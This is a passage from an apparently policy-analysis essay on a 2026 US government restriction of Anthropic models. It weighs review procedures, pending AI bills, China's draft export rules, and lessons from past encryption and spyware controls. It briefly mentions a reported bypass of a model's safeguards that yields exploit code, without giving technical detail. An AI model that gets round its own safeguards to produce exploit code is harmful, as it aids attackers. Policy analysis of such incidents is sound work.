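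If officials had started the review on the morning of Friday 12 June, the agency would have reported on Monday, and Fable 5 would have stayed online over the weekend. Anthropic later found that eight other models could reproduce the exploit code from Amazon's report, and three days should be enough to repeat that test. The agency could also have tried the bypass on harder code, which nobody is known to have done, to see whether Fable 5 would find anything that other models could not. If it did not, the likely remedy would have been the new classifier that Anthropic trained anyway, with the model still on sale.

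The result would have been less favorable to Anthropic if the agency had found something. A temporary order could have lasted up to 30 days before the written decision, longer than the 18 days the models were restricted. The ladder's terms are also vague. Rasser doesn't say where a "narrow" bypass ends and moderate help with misuse begins, which is roughly what Anthropic and the White House disagreed about. Anthropic's severity scale could define the boundary if the government accepted it.

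Mythos 5 fits the ladder less well because the concern was about who had the model. A finding about safeguards doesn't show whether a South Korean partner is trustworthy, so the agency would need both engineers and intelligence on customers.

Foreign customers would fare the same as American ones. In the long run, Rasser wants allies to recognise American security reviews, then agree on common tests, and finally align their export controls. He thinks certification could help American developers sell abroad, as a common security standard helped cloud companies sell to US agencies. A British or Indian ministry might still hesitate to rely on a reviewer in Washington that can also withdraw the product.

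Money is a more immediate obstacle. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites another think tank's estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. Rasser also worries about political or commercial influence on the agency, and proposes fixed terms for its leaders and public funding in place of industry fees. He calls the June shutdown an example of capture because it began with a private report from a competitor, Amazon. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its motive is less clear than he suggests, but the procedure did depend on one chief executive's access to a cabinet secretary.

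### Bills in Congress and Amodei's proposals

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It describes these powers as applying to a model's release, regardless of the customer. A developer would not have to distinguish foreign users from American ones, but a blocked model would be unavailable to both.

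The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* records that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that this version included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, while Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it left the decision to release a seriously dangerous model with the developer. Both accounts can be right if the power was for emergencies and developers made the ordinary release decisions. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards.

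The July text, published as Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These incidents included help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Nothing published about Amazon's finding describes a risk near that scale. An official could more plausibly argue that Mythos 5 would meet the definition if attackers obtained it, since a single attack on a hospital network or a bank could exceed either figure.

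Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement might have changed little at first in June, because the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and raised no objection. The bypass appeared within two days of the release, so the outcome would have depended on when the regulator could withdraw an approval it had just given.

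The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would take effect almost immediately. With that power, Lutnick could have stopped Fable 5 for everyone without calling it an export, but he would have had to show a serious and immediate danger. The letter of 12 June contained no facts for judging whether there was one.

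*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had also worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

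Dario Amodei, whose company the June order affected, wants the government to have a power of this kind. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that an essay he wrote that month endorsed binding pre-release tests, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's, with government power to block unsafe models. They add that the administration "invoked exactly that authority days later", but no such authority existed in law.

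In November Amodei published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which adds evaluators inside laboratories and a power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". Sacks has a point about incentives, because large developers can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. But Amodei is asking for a power that officials could use against Anthropic, and Anthropic would find it harder to fight in court than the June letter. Like the MONITOR Act, his June proposal would probably have let Fable 5 through. A statute also needs a power to recall a model if someone finds a bypass after launch, and a standard for using that power.

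### China's draft controls

China has proposed an export control that would not cover hosted access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreigners through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

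This is close to a control on weights alone. Alibaba could let a bank in São Paulo query a restricted model without a license, but might need one to install the model on the bank's own servers. If the United States had used the same rule in June, Anthropic's customers would have kept access to both models.

China's choice also suits its developers, many of which compete abroad by offering cheap access and downloadable weights. The choice doesn't show that Beijing thinks hosted access is safe, because China has other ways to control a service. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that developers must pass a security assessment before they offer one to the Chinese public. If an American rule exempted hosted access, the US would likewise need another way to deal with dangerous users.

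### What earlier software controls achieved

#### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the US government licensed encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in its export version. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try, so the American version had 2^88 times as many. Netscape eventually let people download the strong version if they declared that they were US citizens or permanent residents.

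Strong encryption reached other countries despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's email program PGP spread abroad after he released it in 1991, and supporters later exported its source code legally as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days on machines at his workplace. In a 1999 survey, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The Clinton administration dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

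For most of a decade, the controls kept encryption weak in much of the ordinary software used outside the United States, though anyone determined could get something better. That presumably helped the NSA, but the public record doesn't show how much. The controls also left a security flaw that researchers found in 2015. Many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

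The comparison with Fable 5 is limited because a copy of PGP kept working without Zimmermann's help, whereas Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide in one evening. A small team could also write a good encryption program from published mathematics, but training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so foreign substitutes should take longer to appear. However, key length gave regulators an exact, public threshold for encryption, and there is no equally good measure of what a model can do.

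The encryption controls were also challenged under the First Amendment. In 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it set no precedent. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections regardless. For other licensing systems, courts have required quick decisions and prompt judicial review, neither of which Section 744.22 provides.

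#### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and civilian technologies whose export should be controlled, and then write their own rules. In December 2013 they added to the lists software for creating and running "intrusion software", which secretly extracts data from a computer or takes control of it. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

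BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, and security researchers objected that it would require licenses for ordinary defensive work, such as sending details of a flaw to the foreign company that had to fix it. BIS withdrew the draft, and the United States renegotiated the text with the other members, with help from Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5. In December 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. BIS published its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, with a broad exception and tighter limits on sales to governments of concern.

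The controls gave governments some power over vendors. Italy revoked the general export license of Hacking Team, a Milan company, in 2016. But their effect depended on whether the licensing government wanted to refuse a license. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed the exports of NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware was later found on the phones of journalists and activists.

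Officials drafting an AI rule would face the same difficulty as in 2015, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same thing. The White House considered "Fix this code" a safeguard bypass, while programmers considered it a routine request. The 2017 exemptions show that negotiators can write a rule around the purpose of an exchange, though the exemptions took years. The comparison is weaker on scale, because a spyware company sells to a limited number of governments and an official can study each sale, whereas Anthropic has tens of millions of customers and answers their requests in seconds. A hosted provider also keeps records and can cut off a customer who lied about the purpose, which a vendor of installed spyware may not be able to do.

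### Whether a delay is worth having

Graylin and Rosenwasser think export controls can't stop the spread of AI and may speed it up. They argue that three years of controls on chips pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. They also point to the Japanese developer Sakana, which advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs, and letting defensive tools spread widely through a mix of open and proprietary models.

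These are good arguments against expecting permanent denial, but weaker evidence that controls achieved nothing, because nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips. OpenRouter's traffic also measures price and popularity more than ability. In mid-2026, two of the leading Chinese laboratories were still secretly sending customers' requests to Claude.

The R Street Institute makes a different objection, that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and a cloud service has no warehouse to inspect. But the shutdown showed that the provider's servers are a very effective chokepoint, although they don't separate users by nationality. The institute's stronger point is that nothing in the June directive prevented an American from sending a model's answers to a foreigner.

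Supporters of controls can accept that the technology will spread and still want to delay it. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that when the Biden administration was considering controls on AI models, key officials privately emphasised that the security risks outweighed the costs. The value of a delay depends on how defenders use the extra time.

In the seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, open-source developers patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws the company had reported to them, or about 14 a week. As a rough estimate, if a control kept a comparable model away from hostile services for nine months, developers working at the same pace would repair about 540 more flaws, a little over a third of those left. That would prevent some attacks, but most of the flaws would still be there after nine months. Money for people to write and test repairs might therefore do as much good as a longer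 delay.

Many maintainers of open-source software live outside the United States. Barring foreigners from using the strongest models would slow these maintainers' repairs as well as attackers' work, wasting part of the time the rule gained. The case for delay is stronger for a temporary restriction on a model like Mythos 5, with vetted defenders exempt wherever they live. A 0Y521 listing could take that form, since BIS would have to renew it each year and could drop it once other countries had equally good models.
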